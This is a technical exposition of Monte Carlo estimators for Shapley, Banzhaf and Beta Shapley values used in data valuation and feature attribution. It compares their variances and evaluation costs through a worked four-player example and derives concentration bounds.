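# Sampling estimators for semi-values and probabilistic values, and how their variances compare

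## Attribution as a cooperative game with weights on coalition size

Semi-values and probabilistic values are scoring rules from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how much of the result to credit to each member. The best known is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Machine learning researchers use such rules to score training examples by how much they help a model, or input features by how much they change a prediction. A player's score is a weighted average of how much the result changes when that player joins different groups of the other players. Because the number of groups doubles with every extra player, most applications must estimate the scores from a sample of groups. The error of the estimate depends on the weights, the rule for drawing the groups, and how fully the estimator uses each group it evaluates.

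### Players, coalitions and utility

A cooperative game has n players and a utility U, a function that gives a number U(S) for every coalition S. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty one, and s stands for its size. If player i is outside S, the marginal contribution of i to S is

Δ = U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S).

Suppose the players are 200 labelled training images, and U(S) is the test accuracy of a classifier trained only on the images in S. If a set of 20 images gives an accuracy of 0.61, and adding image 7 raises it to 0.63, then image 7 has a marginal contribution of 0.02 to that coalition. A mislabelled image often has a negative marginal contribution. Because the empty set has no data to train on, *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) sets U(∅) to the performance of the best constant predictor. For regression, it replaces accuracy with negative mean squared error.

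Suppose the players are the input features of a model that predicts the price of a house from its floor area, age and location. U(S) is the prediction for one particular house when the model is given only the features in S. If the model predicts 300,000 from the area alone and 340,000 from area and location, then location contributes 40,000 to the coalition {area}. Most models need a complete input, so the missing features have to be filled in. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) notes that in practice people use a mean or a random value from the training data. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) defines U(S) as the expected prediction when the features in S keep their observed values and the rest are random. Drawing the rest without regard to the known features can produce houses that could not exist,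 and critics have argued that this leaves the explanation open to manipulation. Drawing them conditionally on the known features avoids the problem but usually requires an approximation. The choice changes U and therefore the scores, so reducing the estimation error does not correct a poor choice.

### Probabilistic values and semi-values

A player's marginal contribution varies from one coalition to the next, so a single score requires some way of averaging. A probabilistic value is the weighted average

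φ_i = Σ p_s [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out player i. The weight p_s of a coalition depends only on its size, is never negative, and satisfies Σ C(n−1, s) p_s = 1, with C(n−1, s) the number of coalitions of size s that the other n−1 players can form. It is often easier to think in terms of the size weight m_s = C(n−1, s) p_s, the total weight on all coalitions of size s together. The size weights for s = 0 to n−1 sum to 1, and φ_i is the average of player i's mean marginal contribution at each size, weighted by m_s.

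Semi-values are the probabilistic values whose weights come from a two-step random draw. First draw a number w between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution μ. Then let each of the other players into the coalition independently with probability w. A particular coalition of size s arises with probability w^s (1−w)^(n−1−s) for a given w, so averaging over w gives

p_s = ∫ w^s (1−w)^(n−1−s) dμ(w).

For each w, these weights sum to 1 over all coalitions because they are the probabilities of the possible outcomes of n−1 independent coin tosses.

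Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, interpreted the formula using random positions on a line from 0 to 1. The other players' positions are uniform and independent, and player i's position is drawn from μ. The score of i is its expected marginal contribution to the coalition of players in front of it. If μ is also uniform, every ordering of the players is equally likely and the result is the Shapley value, with m_s = 1/n at every size. If μ puts all its mass at 1/2, the result is the Banzhaf value, for which every coalition has the same weight p_s = 1/2^(n−1). Any other fixed inclusion probability gives a weighted Banzhaf value.

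In large games, the Shapley and Banzhaf values weight coalition sizes very differently. With 201 players, the Shapley value gives each size from 0 to 200 a weight of 1/201. The Banzhaf size weights follow a binomial distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation of about 7, so coalitions of fewer than 70 players have almost no influence on the score.

### The axioms behind each family

The standard justification for choosing these averages over others is axiomatic: one lists conditions that a scoring rule should meet for every possible utility, then works out which rules satisfy them. Weber did this for a fixed set of players in *Probabilistic values for games* (1988; online 2009), adding the conditions one at a time. Martino (2020) takes the same approach in *Probabilistic values for simplicial complexes* for games in which some coalitions are forbidden.

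The first condition is linearity. If one utility is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. A linear score is therefore a weighted sum of U(S) over all coalitions S.

The dummy axiom then requires that a player who adds the same amount c to every coalition receive a score of c. If the utility equals 1 on S and S ∪ {i} and 0 everywhere else, player i never changes the utility, so the score must be 0 and the coefficients on those two coalitions must cancel. The score is therefore a weighted sum of marginal contributions. If the utility instead equals 1 whenever i is present and 0 otherwise, player i adds 1 to every coalition, so the weights must sum to 1.

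Under monotonicity, no player gets a negative score if adding players never lowers U. For a coalition S that excludes player i, let U equal 1 on every coalition that strictly contains S, and 0 elsewhere. Player i then makes a non-zero marginal contribution only to S, and that contribution is 1. The score of i therefore equals the weight on S, so the weight can't be negative.

The axioms so far allow each coalition to have its own weight, and the weights can differ between players. Under symmetry, renaming the players only renames the scores, so the weight can depend only on the coalition's size and must be the same for every player. The probabilistic values as defined above are therefore exactly the values that satisfy linearity, the dummy axiom, monotonicity and symmetry.

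The Shapley value adds efficiency, the condition that the scores of all players sum to U(N) − U(∅), where N is the set of all n players. Only one rule satisfies this condition. In the sum of scores, the coefficient of U(S) for a coalition S of size s, with s between 1 and n−1, gets p_(s−1) from each of the s members of S and −p_s from each of the n−s players outside it. Efficiency requires this coefficient to be zero, so s p_(s−1) = (n−s) p_s, which the binomial coefficients convert to m_(s−1) = m_s. All n size weights are therefore equal, so each is 1/n.

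Semi-values arise from a different extra condition. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, showed that on a fixed set of players any non-negative size weights that sum to 1 will do. They then looked for rules that apply to games of every size at once, with players from an infinite universe. In that setting, enlarging the game by a player who never contributes anything must leave the other scores alone. For each old coalition S the larger game has two coalitions with the same marginal contribution, one with the new player and one without, so the weights for n and n+1 players must satisfy

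p_s (n players) = p_s (n+1 players) + p_(s+1) (n+1 players).

The mixture formula satisfies this extra condition because (1−w) + w = 1. The converse, that every family of weights satisfying the condition comes from exactly one distribution μ, is harder to prove. Dubey and colleagues proved it in two ways, by recognising the weights as moments of a distribution and by applying de Finetti's theorem on exchangeable random variables. *TreeGrad-Ranker* calls the condition consistency.

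One baseline in Kwon and Zou's experiments is a probabilistic value but, with three or more players, not a semi-value. It scores a training example by its average marginal contribution to coalitions of size 1, so m_1 = 1 and all other size weights are zero. A semi-value can have m_0 = 0 only if w is always 1, which would put all the weight on the largest coalition size. The distinction makes little practical difference when scoring one fixed dataset, but it matters if the scores are to keep their meaning as the dataset grows.

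Papers define these terms differently. In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), as in Weber's original usage, a probabilistic value may weight each coalition separately, and a "semivalue" is any rule whose weights depend only on coalition size. Kwon and Zou, like *Data Banzhaf* (2022), define a semivalue by linearity, the dummy or null player axiom, and symmetry. They don't mention monotonicity, so strictly speaking their definition allows negative weights. The narrower usage here follows Li and Yu (2024) in *One Sample Fits All*, where probabilistic values are weighted by size and semi-values are mixtures.

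Whether to insist on efficiency depends on what the scores are for. Weber's chapter *Probabilistic values for games* distinguishes dividing a payoff, where the shares have to add up to the total, from judging one's own prospects in a game, where the players' separate judgements need not add up to anything in particular. Kwon and Zou argue that data valuation is closer to the second case, because multiplying every score by the same positive constant breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking of the data unchanged. That argument is sound for rankings, but moving from the Shapley value to another semi-value does more than rescale the scores. It changes the relative weight of small and large coalitions and can reorder the players. Rescaling to restore the total can also give odd results. Weber showed that when Banzhaf values are normalised to sum to 1, giving up a little voting weight can increase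 the large voters' share in voting games with a few large voters and very many small ones.

All the rules considered here are linear, and linearity has its critics too. Li and colleagues point out that a linear rule compresses 2^n utilities into n scores, and they prove that for some pairs of feature sets, no test based on those scores can reliably determine which set does better on their ranking objective. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) gives a two-player example where the loss of information is easy to see.

 

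In the XOR game of *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, the utility is 1 when exactly one of the two players is present and 0 otherwise. Each player contributes +1 when joining the empty coalition and −1 when joining the other player, so both have a Shapley value of 0 even though joining always changes the utility.

### Size weights of the Beta Shapley values

Kwon and Zou proposed a convenient two-parameter family of semi-values. In Beta(α, β) the inclusion probability w has density

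w^(β−1) (1−w)^(α−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) = ∫ w^(β−1) (1−w)^(α−1) dw is the beta function, with the integral running from 0 to 1. Putting this density into the mixture formula multiplies powers of w and 1−w that are already there, so the integral is again a beta function:

p_s = B(s+β, n−1−s+α) / B(α, β).

Multiplying by the number of coalitions of size s gives the size weights:

m_s = C(n−1, s) B(s+β, n−1−s+α) / B(α, β).

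This is the beta-binomial distribution. The average coalition size is (n−1)β/(α+β), so a large α favours small coalitions and a large β favours large ones. When α = β = 1, the formula reduces to m_s = 1/n, which gives the Shapley value. As β grows with α fixed at 1, the rule approaches leave-one-out, which scores a player only by its marginal contribution to the coalition of all other players.

There is no need to evaluate beta functions in practice, because successive size weights have a simple ratio:

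m_(s+1) / m_s = [(n−1−s)(s+β)] / [(s+1)(n−2−s+α)].

One can start from any positive number at s = 0, apply the ratio repeatedly, and divide by the total at the end.

The parameters of the Beta(α, β) Shapley value are in the reverse of the usual order in statistics, which often causes mistakes. For this value, w follows the distribution that textbooks and software libraries call Beta(β, α). Sampling w by passing 4 and 1, in that order, to a standard Beta random number generator therefore gives the weights of the Beta(1, 4) Shapley value instead of Beta(4, 1).

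Differences in how papers number coalition sizes can also cause confusion. Witter and colleagues number the weights from 0 to n−1 by the size of the coalition before the player joins, as above. Li and Yu number from 1 to n, so their p_(s+1) and m_(s+1) are the p_s and m_s used here. Kwon and Zou also start at 1 and scale their weights to sum to n instead of 1, so the Shapley value has a normalised weight of 1 at every size.

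### A four-player example

We can check these formulas by hand on a small game, and later use it to compare estimators exactly. The game has four interchangeable players, so the utility U depends only on how many of them are present. U is 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 for coalitions of size 0 to 4. The players could be four equally useful training examples, with U as the gain in accuracy over a constant predictor. Any player's marginal contribution is 0.4 to the empty coalition, 0.2 to a coalition of one, 0.1 to a coalition of two and 0.05 to a coalition of three. Such diminishing returns are typical of training data.

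For Beta(4, 1) with n = 4, the ratios between successive size weights are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. Starting from 20 gives 20, 10, 4 and 1, which sum to 35. The score of each player is therefore

(20 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.05) / 35 = 10.45 / 35 = 0.2986.

The other rules work in the same way.

| Rule | Size weights for s = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Score of each player | Sum of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
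| Beta(4, 1) | (20, 10, 4, 1)/35 | 0.2986 | 1.1943 |
| Shapley, Beta(1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1)/4 | 0.1875 | 0.7500 |
| Banzhaf | (1, 3, 3, 1)/8 | 0.1688 | 0.6750 |
| Beta(1, 4) | (1, 4, 10, 20)/35 | 0.0914 | 0.3657 |

Only the Shapley scores sum to 0.75, the utility of the coalition of all four players. For the same player in the same game, the Beta(4, 1) score is more than three times the Beta(1, 4) score, only because the weights differ. Different weights suit different uses. An estimator that draws coalitions from the wrong distribution without correcting for it can therefore have a large error, however many coalitions it draws.

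The game is deliberately simplified so that all coalitions of the same size give the same marginal contribution. In a real dataset, two coalitions of 20 images can give different marginal contributions, so an estimator has to handle variation within each size as well as between sizes.

### Error and cost

An estimate computed from randomly drawn coalitions is itself random, and a second run would give a different number. Its bias is the difference between its average over many runs and the true score. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true score, combines the two:

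mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The Shapley value to be estimated in the four-player game is 0.1875. Leave-one-out always returns 0.05, so it has no variance, but its bias is −0.1375 and its mean squared error is 0.0189. Another estimator picks a coalition size from 0 to 3 uniformly at random and reports a single marginal contribution at that size. The four possible results average to 0.1875, so this estimator is unbiased, but its variance is 0.0180. With one draw, its mean squared error is therefore about the same as that of leave-one-out. Averaging ten independent draws reduces the variance to 0.0018, while repeating leave-one-out does not reduce its error.

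Variance depends on the spread of the marginal contributions and cannot be inferred from the size of the score. In the XOR game, both players have a Shapley value of 0, but a single random marginal contribution is either +1 or −1, so its variance is 1.

The error across all n players is usually measured by summing the squared errors. Li and Yu measure an estimator's efficiency by its query count, the number of utility evaluations it needs for an (ε, δ)-approximation. This means that the Euclidean distance between the vector of estimates and the vector of true scores is at least ε with probability at most δ. By Markov's inequality, that probability is at most the total mean squared error divided by ε², so if an unbiased estimator has total variance V/T after T samples, T = V/(ε²δ) samples are enough. This bound is often loose, and for bounded utilities sharper inequalities replace the factor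 1/δ with a logarithm of 1/δ.

Utility evaluations take up nearly all the computing time, since each one requires running a model again or, for training data, retraining it. Their number is therefore the natural measure of how much computation a method needs. An exact computation for all players requires evaluating U on all 2^n coalitions. That is about 16.8 million coalitions for the 24 training images that Li and Yu used with a small neural network in one comparison, and about 1.6 × 10^60 for 200 images. Faster exact methods exist for utilities with a special structure, such as the predictions of linear models and decision trees, but not for models in general.

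A single marginal contribution requires two evaluations, one with the player and one without, so 1,000 evaluations give 500 separate marginal contributions, or five per player in a game with 100 players. Comparing estimators by the number of samples can therefore mislead, since one method's sample may require twice as many evaluations as another's. Counting evaluations is also imperfect for training data, because training a model on ten examples normally takes much less compute than training one on ten thousand. A method that favours small coalitions may therefore finish sooner than its evaluation count suggests.

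The variance considered so far comes only from the choice of coalitions. Training a neural network is often also random, so two runs on the same coalition can give different accuracies. *Data Banzhaf* argues for the Banzhaf value on the grounds that it is robust to this noise. Fixing the random seed for each coalition makes U deterministic, so the formulas for sampling variance apply unchanged, but the scores then depend on the seeds chosen.

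## Sampling lift: drawing coalitions in proportion to their weight

The weights p_s of a probabilistic value are never negative and sum to 1 over all coalitions, so they can serve as probabilities. Sampling lift (SL) draws coalitions with exactly these probabilities and takes the plain average of the marginal contributions. To score player i, repeat two steps T times:

1. Draw a coalition S of the other n−1 players, where each coalition of size s has probability p_s.
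2. Evaluate U(S ∪ {i}) and U(S), and record the difference Δ.

The estimate is the mean of the T differences. Each difference has expected value Σ p_s Δ = φ_i, so the estimate is unbiased for every T. The estimator that picked a size from 0 to 3 at random in the four-player game was sampling lift for the Shapley value with T = 1.

Witter and colleagues call sampling lift the standard Monte Carlo estimator. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* places it among the inverse-probability-weighted averages, which multiply each observation by its target weight divided by its sampling probability. In sampling lift, the target weight equals the sampling probability, so the multiplier is always 1. Weighted sampling lift draws from a different distribution, so its multipliers vary.

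### Two ways to draw the coalition

Step 1 needs a way to draw from the 2^(n−1) coalitions without listing them all. One option is to draw a size s with probability m_s, then pick s of the other players uniformly at random. A particular coalition of size s then has probability m_s / C(n−1, s), which is p_s by definition. This works for any probabilistic value.

For a semi-value, one can instead draw an inclusion probability w from μ and then use w to draw a coalition. This two-step draw defines the semi-value, so it gives the same p_s, and it requires only a random number generator for μ rather than a table of size weights.

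For the Shapley value with four players, two ways of sampling a coalition from the three players other than the one being valued give the same probability of drawing a particular pair. Drawing a size uniformly and then a coalition of that size gives 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Drawing an inclusion probability w uniformly from [0, 1] and then including each player independently with probability w gives ∫₀¹ w²(1−w) dw = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the general form of this calculation, in which the binomial probability of each size integrates to 1/n when w is uniform.

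Each coalition has the same probability under both procedures, so with T independent draws their errors have the same distribution, including the same variance. *DU-Shapley* (2023) lists the version with a fresh uniform w for each coalition as a competing method called Owen-Shapley. This method is sampling lift for the Shapley value, so any difference between the two in a benchmark would be random noise.

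### Origin in portfolio attribution

The term "lift" comes from finance, where Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021)用 it for a marginal contribution in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*. They divide a portfolio's performance among features of the investment process, such as a return forecast or a risk limit. These features are the players, each switched on or off, and the utility is a performance measure taken from a backtest, a simulation on historical data. In one small example, the portfolio returns 6.4% with neither feature, 5.2% with country allocation alone, 9.4% with stock selection alone and 8.3% with both. The lift of country allocation is −1.2 points without stock selection and −1.1 points with it, so its Shapley value is the average, −1.15 points.

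Moehle and colleagues' larger example has seven features and therefore only 128 configurations, few enough to evaluate in full. For processes with more features, they propose two sampling schemes. One draws random orders of the features, following earlier work by Castro, Gómez and Tejada. The other is "sampling lifts", which they believed to be new, although it had close predecessors. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) had already grouped a player's coalitions by size and sampled within each group. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) had averaged marginal contributions to coalitions drawn by inclusion probability. Moehle and colleagues published their paper in the *Journal of Investment Management* in 2022, and later work usually cites that version.

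Moehle and colleagues considered only the Shapley value. Li and Yu (2024), in *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*, use "sampling lift" more broadly, to mean drawing coalitions in proportion to their weights under any probabilistic value.

Moehle and colleagues tested their two schemes on a ten-player game with a quadratic utility, U = xᵀPx, where x has a one for each active feature and P is a random positive semidefinite matrix. Sampling lifts had the lower error at every number of distinct configurations evaluated. Rescaling the scores to sum to the correct total made them slightly less accurate.

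That result probably doesn't hold for large games. In a random order, the players ahead of player i form a coalition with exactly the Shapley probabilities, so a single marginal contribution has the same variance under both schemes. But one order yields n marginal contributions from n+1 evaluations, while sampling lift needs 2n evaluations to yield as many. When coalitions rarely repeat, random orders should therefore have about half the total variance for the same number of evaluations. With ten players there are only 1,024 coalitions, so repeats are common, and saved results can be reused without new evaluations.

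The paper also contains two errors that matter to anyone implementing its method. First, it gives size s the probability s!(n−s−1)!/n!, which is the probability of one coalition of that size. The correct size probability is 1/n. With four players the printed probabilities are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which sum to 2/3. Rescaled to sum to 1, they would make the estimator converge to 0.206 in the four-player game, where the Shapley value is 0.1875. The quadratic test could not have revealed this error, because for a quadratic utility any size weights that are symmetric about the middle give the Shapley value. If the code followed the printed formula, it mostly drew the smallest and largest coalitions. There are few of these, so they soon repeat, and that alone could have favoured sampling lifts in a comparison by distinct configurations. Second, the printed formula subtracts the baseline U(∅)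 from every score, which is harmless only if the baseline is zero.

### Variance of one draw

The variance of a random number is its mean square minus the square of its mean. Let a_s be the mean of Δ² over all coalitions of size s that leave out player i. A draw has size s with probability m_s, so its mean square is Σ m_s a_s and its variance is

σ² = Σ m_s a_s − φ².

The average of T independent draws has variance σ²/T and standard error σ/√T.

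In the four-player game the marginal contributions at sizes 0 to 3 are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, so a_s is 0.16, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025. For the Shapley value,

σ² = (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025)/4 − 0.1875² = 0.05313 − 0.03516 = 0.0180.

For the Banzhaf value the size weights are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so

σ² = (0.16 + 3 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.01 + 0.0025)/8 − 0.16875² = 0.0106.

| Rule | Score | Variance of one draw | Standard error, 100 draws | Standard error as share of score |
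|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.2986 | 0.0149 | 0.0122 | 4.1% |
| Shapley | 0.1875 | 0.0180 | 0.0134 | 7.1% |
| Banzhaf | 0.1688 | 0.0106 | 0.0103 | 6.1% |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.0914 | 0.0051 | 0.0071 | 7.8% |

Beta(1, 4) has the smallest standard error but the largest relative standard error, because it mostly draws large coalitions, to which any player adds little. The rule that looks easiest to estimate therefore depends on whether one cares about absolute or relative error.

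To see where the variance comes from, let d_s be the mean marginal contribution at size s, and v_s the variance among coalitions of that size. Then

σ² = Σ m_s v_s + Σ m_s (d_s − φ)².

Coalitions of equal size are interchangeable in the four-player game, so the first sum is zero and all the variance comes from differences between sizes. The Banzhaf value has a lower variance than the Shapley value here because its estimator draws the empty coalition, with its large contribution of 0.4, half as often.

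In practice σ² is unknown, but we can estimate it without more evaluations by summing the squared distances of the recorded differences from their average and dividing by T−1. This estimate can be far too low if a few rare coalitions account for most of the variance and none of them has been drawn yet.

### Spreading the inclusion probabilities evenly

Independent draws of w leave gaps and clusters. Spreading the values evenly over their range removes part of the variance. Let e(w) be the expected marginal contribution when the other players join with probability w. The variance of one draw has two parts, the average variance at a given w and the variance of e(w) as w changes. For the four-player game,

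e(w) = 0.4(1−w)³ + 0.6w(1−w)² + 0.3w²(1−w) + 0.05w³.

With w uniform, e(w) has a variance of 0.0102. The remaining 0.0078 is variance at a given w.

We can cut the range from 0 to 1 into 100 equal intervals and draw one w at random inside each. The estimate stays unbiased, because a w from a randomly chosen interval is still uniform on the whole range. The 0.0102 of variance that comes from w almost disappears, and the standard error of 100 draws falls from 0.0134 to 0.0088. For other semi-values, we get w by passing these evenly spread numbers through the inverse cumulative distribution function of μ. The method doesn't help with a weighted Banzhaf value, which has only one w.

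Reusing each w for several coalitions increases the variance. With M coalitions per w, the variance after T draws in total is (0.0078 + 0.0102M)/T, so M = 2 raises it by more than half compared with M = 1.

Okhrati and Lipani's method, Owen sampling, builds on Guillermo Owen's 1972 proof that the Shapley value is the integral of e(w) from 0 to 1. It sets w to 0, 1/Q, 2/Q and so on up to 1 instead of choosing it at random, draws M coalitions at each value, and divides the sum of the marginal contributions by QM. Since there are Q+1 values of w, a player who adds c to every coalition gets a score of c(1 + 1/Q) instead of c. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) point out this bias in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* and propose unbiased alternatives that use stratified sampling.

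In the four-player game with Q = 10, Owen sampling has an expected value of 0.2104, while the true score is 0.1875. Dividing by (Q+1)M lowers the expected value to 0.1913, which is still too high because the two end points should count only half. The bias shrinks quickly on a finer grid. With Q = 1,000 and M = 2, the setting in Okhrati and Lipani's main accuracy test, it would be about 0.0002 in this game, a tenth of the standard error. Increasing Q is enough for the estimate to converge to the exact value, although Okhrati and Lipani write that M must grow too. The draws at different grid points are independent, so their errors average out.

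A better integration rule also helps. Liu and colleagues use Simpson's rule, which weights the points of an even grid 1, 4, 2, 4 and so on, ending in 1. It is exact for polynomials up to degree three, and e(w) has degree at most n−1, so with four players three points are enough:

(e(0) + 4e(½) + e(1))/6 = (0.4 + 4 × 0.16875 + 0.05)/6 = 0.1875.

Their full method also changes how often it draws each coalition size at a given w. They prove that this change makes it estimate a different semi-value, which favours the smallest and largest coalitions.

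Okhrati and Lipani measured the gain from even spacing on a neural network that predicts credit card default from 15 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. Over 50 test cases with 2,000 samples each, the mean squared error was 0.56 millionths for random orders and 0.32 millionths for Owen sampling. A variant that pairs each coalition with its complement had an error of 0.12 millionths.

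In the four-player game, pairing matches size 0 with size 3 and size 1 with size 2, so each pair averages either 0.225 or 0.15. The variance of a pair's average is 0.0014, compared with 0.0090 for the average of two independent draws. This gain depends on small and large coalitions giving errors in opposite directions. If a player contributed most to the smallest and largest coalitions and least to those in between, the two members of a pair would err in the same direction, and pairing could do worse than independent draws.

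Even with perfectly spaced values of w, the coalition size varies at each w. Fixing the number of draws at each size removes this variation too, but one must then choose that number for each size.

### Evaluations needed for all players

Each draw takes two evaluations and updates one player's score, so T draws for each of n players take 2nT evaluations. Li and Yu adapt a proof from *Data Banzhaf* to work out how large T must be for an (ε, δ)-approximation.

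Suppose the utility lies between 0 and u, as accuracy does with u = 1. Every marginal contribution then lies between −u and u. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it gives

P(|φ̂_i − φ_i| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−Tt²/(2u²)),

where φ̂_i is the estimate for player i. If every player's error is below ε/√n, the sum of squared errors is below ε², so the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true scores is below ε. The probability that at least one player misses this target is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, which is known as the union bound. Therefore

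P(‖φ̂ − φ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ 2n exp(−Tε²/(2nu²)).

The right-hand side is at most δ once T ≥ (2nu²/ε²) log(2n/δ). Multiplying by 2n gives a total of

(4n²u²/ε²) log(2n/δ)

evaluations, or O(n² log n) for fixed u, ε and δ. One factor of n arises because each player needs separate draws, and the other because each player's error must be below ε/√n instead of ε.

Li and Yu assume |U| ≤ u, which also allows negative utilities. Marginal contributions can then be as large as 2u, so the 2u² in the exponent should be 8u², which quadruples the total. *One Sample Fits All* uses this larger constant. The smaller one is correct when the utility is accuracy, which is never negative.

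The union bound holds even if the players' errors are correlated, so players can share draws. In their code, Li and Yu draw a coalition S for one player i and convert it for every other player j by swapping i and j. If j is outside S, the coalition stays the same and U(S) is already known. If j is in S, adding j back to the swapped coalition gives S ∪ {i}, whose utility is also known. Each other player then needs only one new evaluation, so a program that saves its results needs n+1 evaluations per round instead of 2n. This nearly halves the number of evaluations, but the total is still of order n² log n. Estimators that use every evaluation for all players can remove a factor of n for many rules.

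The bound can be extremely loose, because it allows for marginal contributions as large as the whole range of the utility. With 100 training examples, accuracy as the utility, ε = 0.01 (an error of about 0.001 per example) and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 16.6 million draws per player, or 3.3 billion evaluations in total. If no marginal contribution is larger than 0.01 in absolute value, the same argument with 0.01 in place of u gives 1,659 draws per player and about 332,000 evaluations in total, 10,000 times fewer.

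Such a strict limit rarely holds for every coalition. The first example of a class can raise accuracy a great deal when the coalition is small. Bernstein's inequality handles this case better, because it uses the variance together with a loose limit b on how far a marginal contribution can be from its mean:

P(|φ̂_i − φ_i| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−Tt²/(2σ² + 2bt/3)).

With σ² = 0.0001 and b = 2, the largest b possible when accuracy is the utility, about 12,700 draws per player are enough. This takes 2.5 million evaluations, still 1,300 times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires.

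The total number of draws needed also grows more slowly with n when marginal contributions are small. Suppose each player adds c/(s+1) to every coalition of size s, a simple model of diminishing returns. For the Shapley value, the variance of one draw is then at most (c²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), so the sum over all n players stays below 1.65c² however large n is. By the Markov bound, the number of draws needed per player no longer depends on n, so the total grows only in proportion to n.

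However, the scores also shrink, to about c log(n)/n each, so a fixed ε becomes easier to meet as the game grows. To keep the error at a fixed percentage of the scores, ε has to shrink with them, and the number of evaluations again grows in proportion to n²/(log n)², almost as fast as n².

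## Weighted sampling lift: reweighting coalitions drawn for the Shapley value

Sampling lift draws its coalitions for one set of weights, so comparing Beta(16, 1), Beta(4, 1) and the Shapley value takes three runs, each with newly trained models. Weighted sampling lift (WSL) needs only one run. It always draws coalitions with the Shapley weights, then multiplies each marginal contribution by the ratio of the coalition's target weight to its Shapley weight. For example, if the target gives a coalition three times its Shapley weight, the marginal contribution to that coalition is multiplied by three.

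Under the Shapley weights, a particular coalition of size s has probability 1/(n C(n−1, s)). The importance weight is the target weight divided by this probability:

p_s × n C(n−1, s) = n m_s.

To score player i, WSL repeats three steps T times:

1. Draw a size s uniformly from 0 to n−1, then draw a coalition S of that size uniformly from the other players.
2. Evaluate U(S ∪ {i}) and U(S), and take the difference Δ.
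3. Multiply Δ by n m_s.

The estimate is the mean of the T products. For the Shapley value, every importance weight is 1, so WSL and sampling lift are the same estimator.

### Kwon and Zou's procedure and stopping rule

Kwon and Zou used this estimator for the Beta Shapley values. Their pseudocode computes the n importance weights once, from the closed formula. In each round, it then draws a new size and a new coalition for every player and updates that player's running average. Each round takes 2n evaluations.

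The rounds end when the Gelman–Rubin statistic of every player falls below 1.0005, with ten chains. This statistic comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, where each draw depends on the one before and a chain can get stuck in one region. It compares the averages of several chains with the spread inside them. In its usual form, for chains of length L,

R² = 1 − 1/L + V/W,

where V is the variance of the chain averages and W is the average variance within a chain. Practitioners often stop at R = 1.1, so 1.0005 looks very strict.

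For independent draws, however, V is about W/L from the start, so R is close to 1 however noisy the draws are. The strict threshold still forces a long run. If a player's chain averages have twice the expected variance, R² − 1 is 1/L, and the player passes only after about 1,000 draws per chain. But multiplying all the draws by ten would change neither R nor the stopping time. The rule therefore stops after roughly the same number of draws whether the target's variance is large or small, and the scores are less accurate when it is large. A limit on the standard error would control the accuracy directly.

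### One set of draws for every choice of weights

Kwon and Zou's pseudocode keeps only a running average for one choice of weights. Li and Yu point out that a program can instead store the marginal contributions separately for each coalition size and reweight them later. For each player, let D_s be the sum of the marginal contributions recorded at size s, before any weighting. The estimate for any size weights is then

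φ̂ = (n/T) Σ m_s D_s.

With 200 players this means storing 40,000 sums, which is negligible next to the cost of training the models. It is worth storing the sums of squares Q_s as well, because they give an estimate of the variance of one weighted draw for every candidate rule:

(n²/T) Σ m_s² Q_s − φ̂².

Replacing n² m_s² with n m_s gives the variance sampling lift would have for the same rule. One WSL run is therefore enough to judge whether a separate sampling lift run would be worthwhile.

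Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, showed how much time such reuse can save in feature attribution. For each prediction, they estimated every feature's mean marginal contribution at each coalition size once, then tried 13 sets of size weights. On a fraud dataset, the estimation took an average of 20.7 seconds per prediction, and choosing among the weights took 0.18 seconds. They needed no importance weights because they averaged within each size, but their method also saves time by reusing stored contributions.

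Reweighting can't correct errors in the estimated utility. In a simulation with a linear model and 100 correlated features, Kwon and Zou found that the relative error was largest for the marginal contribution to the largest coalition. Only one coalition contains all the other features, so sampling cannot have caused that error. It must have come from their estimate of U, which used a separate model trained to predict from incomplete inputs. Any rule that gives more weight to large coalitions will have this error no matter how many coalitions are drawn.

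WSL also works when some size weights are negative, which the definition of a semivalue in *Beta Shapley* allows. Sampling lift can't handle that case directly because probabilities can't be negative.

### Unbiasedness and variance

The proof that WSL is unbiased takes one line. Summing over all coalitions S that leave out player i, the expected value of a weighted draw is

Σ [1/(n C(n−1, s))] × n m_s × Δ = Σ [m_s / C(n−1, s)] Δ = Σ p_s Δ = φ.

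The proof requires that every coalition with a non-zero target weight can be drawn. The Shapley weights guarantee this, since each coalition size has probability 1/n.

As before, let a_s be the mean of Δ² over the coalitions of size s. A draw has size s with probability 1/n, and the weighted contribution then has mean square n² m_s² a_s. The variance of one weighted draw is therefore

σ²_WSL = n Σ m_s² a_s − φ².

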